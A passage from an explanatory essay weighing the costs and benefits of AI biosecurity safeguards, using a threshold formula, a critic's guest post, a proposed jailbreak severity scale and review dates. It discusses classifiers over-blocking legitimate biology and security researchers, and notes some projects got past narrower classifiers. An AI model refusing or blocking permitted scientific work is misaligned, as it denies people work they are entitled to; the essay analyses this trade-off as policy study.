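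Anthropic draws a different conclusion from its biology cases. Because a classifier can't tell what a skilled user intends, the company thinks the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through trusted access, supported by stored records. That may well block fewer scientists. It would also reduce privacy and disadvantage researchers without a suitable institution, and an accurate value of C has to include both effects.

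### From a mild measure to a heavy one

A classifier that does little harm today could still be a mistake if it led to something much worse. Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a June 2026 guest post by an anonymous biologist, makes this objection. The biologist argues that Anthropic partly brought the June order on itself by comparing advanced AI to nuclear weapons and calling for regulation, and warns that "the Leviathan, once awakened, defies control." The biologist fears that biology will be next, and that a government might require every new model to block as much as Fable 5 did at its launch.

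The formula can include this risk. Let q be the added chance that a designation leads to a heavier measure, and H the cost of that measure. The threshold becomes:

p > (C + qH) / (rL)

If q is 5% and H is $2 billion, the extra term is $100 million, which raises the threshold for the $10 million safeguard elevenfold, from 0.2% to 2.2%. The proportional increase is larger for safeguards that look cheaper.

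It is hard to say how large q is in practice. Officials used Anthropic's warnings to justify the June order, but they had other reasons too. OpenAI's designation of GPT-5.3-Codex four months earlier had led to no similar order. GPT-6 Astra has the highest designation, yet Campus Technology describes it as OpenAI's most capable broadly deployed model.

Doing nothing also risks heavier measures. If an unguarded model contributed to a serious attack, governments would probably respond much more harshly than they did to a jailbreak. Only the difference between the risk from acting and the risk from doing nothing belongs in the formula, and it could be negative.

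Vague public alarm seems to increase the risk. A designation that names the ability, the evidence for it and the safeguards that follow gives officials something specific to check. After the order, Anthropic proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks from 0 to 4, partly so that companies and governments could describe a danger in the same terms. An agreed scale might have helped in the June dispute.

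### The burden of proof

The anonymous biologist also rejects the starting point of the argument from cheapness. The biologist argues that all technology is dual-use, so anyone who wants strong regulation of a particular technology has to show that its balance of harm and benefit is unusually bad. Products that companies build to satisfy customers have rarely been so dangerous that governments needed to restrict them in advance. As a warning, the biologist notes that the United States once classed cryptography as a munition.

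Cremieux's guest writer gives several reasons to doubt that AI meets this standard in biology. AI's abilities grow gradually, which leaves time to respond. Real biology depends on slow experiments that reasoning can't replace. Outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's tests of biological risk, and a biology benchmark the company released contains apparent errors, including a question about a human organ whose data seem to come from mice.

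Gradual progress helps only if somebody can tell when a model crosses a dangerous capability threshold, and precautionary designations exist because current tests can't determine that. The benchmark errors concern general data analysis, not weapons, and the writer admits not checking every question. The post relies on essays by its sponsor, Mechanize, for the claim about gradual progress, and Mechanize builds training environments that leading AI companies use.

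The complaint about secret tests is stronger. If a developer estimates p by methods that nobody else can examine, it can justify almost any safeguard. Publishing tests of weapon-making ability could help attackers, but institutes such as AISI can examine the tests in private and report their conclusions.

Those who favour early action point first to how much could be lost. Anthropic argues that an attack with a virus could spread far beyond its target, unlike weapons whose effects stay local. It adds that cheaper synthetic DNA and standard laboratory kits have removed some of the practical obstacles that used to protect the public. There may also never be proof of intent. Anthropic notes that most of the thousands of researchers in the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme believed they were doing basic or defensive science.

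A large L isn't enough to justify a safeguard, however, because with a large enough loss the formula would justify any safeguard on any suspicion. C could also be large, since AI could save millions of lives through biology, according to the guest post. If L includes a small chance of a catastrophe, C also has to include a small chance that the safeguard delays a major cure.

In the first example, waiting until the probability of danger reached 90% would make sense only if the safeguard cost $4.5 billion. Critics who want proof before any safeguard are therefore assuming either that safeguards are extremely expensive or that they hardly work. The eight cases don't support that assumption for a narrow classifier. They come closer to supporting it for the June order, which took both models away from everyone and may have prevented very little.

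The demand is also more reasonable when the measure comes from a government, as in the cases the post mainly discusses, because people can't opt out of a law the way they can leave a company that blocks too much. A legal requirement also applies to small developers, who are much less able to bear the fixed costs of testing and maintaining a classifier.

### Narrower safeguards and review dates

A middle view is that hidden costs are a reason to make safeguards narrower and review them on fixed dates, but not a reason to wait for proof. The cases mostly support this view, because much of the cost came from how broad the safeguards were and how long they lasted. Anthropic, for example, removed most of Fable 5's biology blocks by rewriting the classifier, but kept the designation.

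Review dates matter because r changes. Anthropic's proposed jailbreak scale illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before anyone knew of it would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner can detect the flaw.

Safeguards lose value in the same way. A safeguard that costs $100 million and prevents half of a $10 billion loss has a threshold of 2%. If downloadable models then catch up and r falls from 50% to 10%, the threshold rises to 10%. If p stays at 5%, the safeguard was worth having at launch but no longer is. Downloadable models have recently been 4 to 7 months behind in hacking ability, so a review every six months would be sensible in that field.

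Reviews could go wrong if developers compared themselves with their least careful competitor. Each could drop a safeguard because the others lacked it, leaving all of them with less protection than any of them wanted. A downloadable model is a fair comparison because nobody can withdraw it, but a competitor's lax policy is a weaker reason to drop a safeguard because the competitor could still tighten it.

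Defenders of broad safeguards can also point out that three of Anthropic's five biology cases got past the narrower classifiers. This shows that narrowness has a drawback, but it's hard to tell how serious it is, because the three projects may have been harmless. Blocking all such work would have stopped them, along with a great many medical projects.

The critics' best reply to the middle view is that reviews may change nothing. The developer would be judging its own safeguards, and the specialists most affected by them are too few to put much pressure on the developer. Reviews would be more likely to matter if the developer stated, when it made the designation, what result would lead it to lift the safeguards, and if an outside body saw the evidence.

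The review would also need figures that developers don't publish. Developers could report how often their classifiers block accounts that mainly do biology or security work, instead of giving one average for all users. They could also ask a sample of blocked users what they did next. Neither step requires knowing whether the model is dangerous, so a developer could begin both on the day it makes a precautionary designation.
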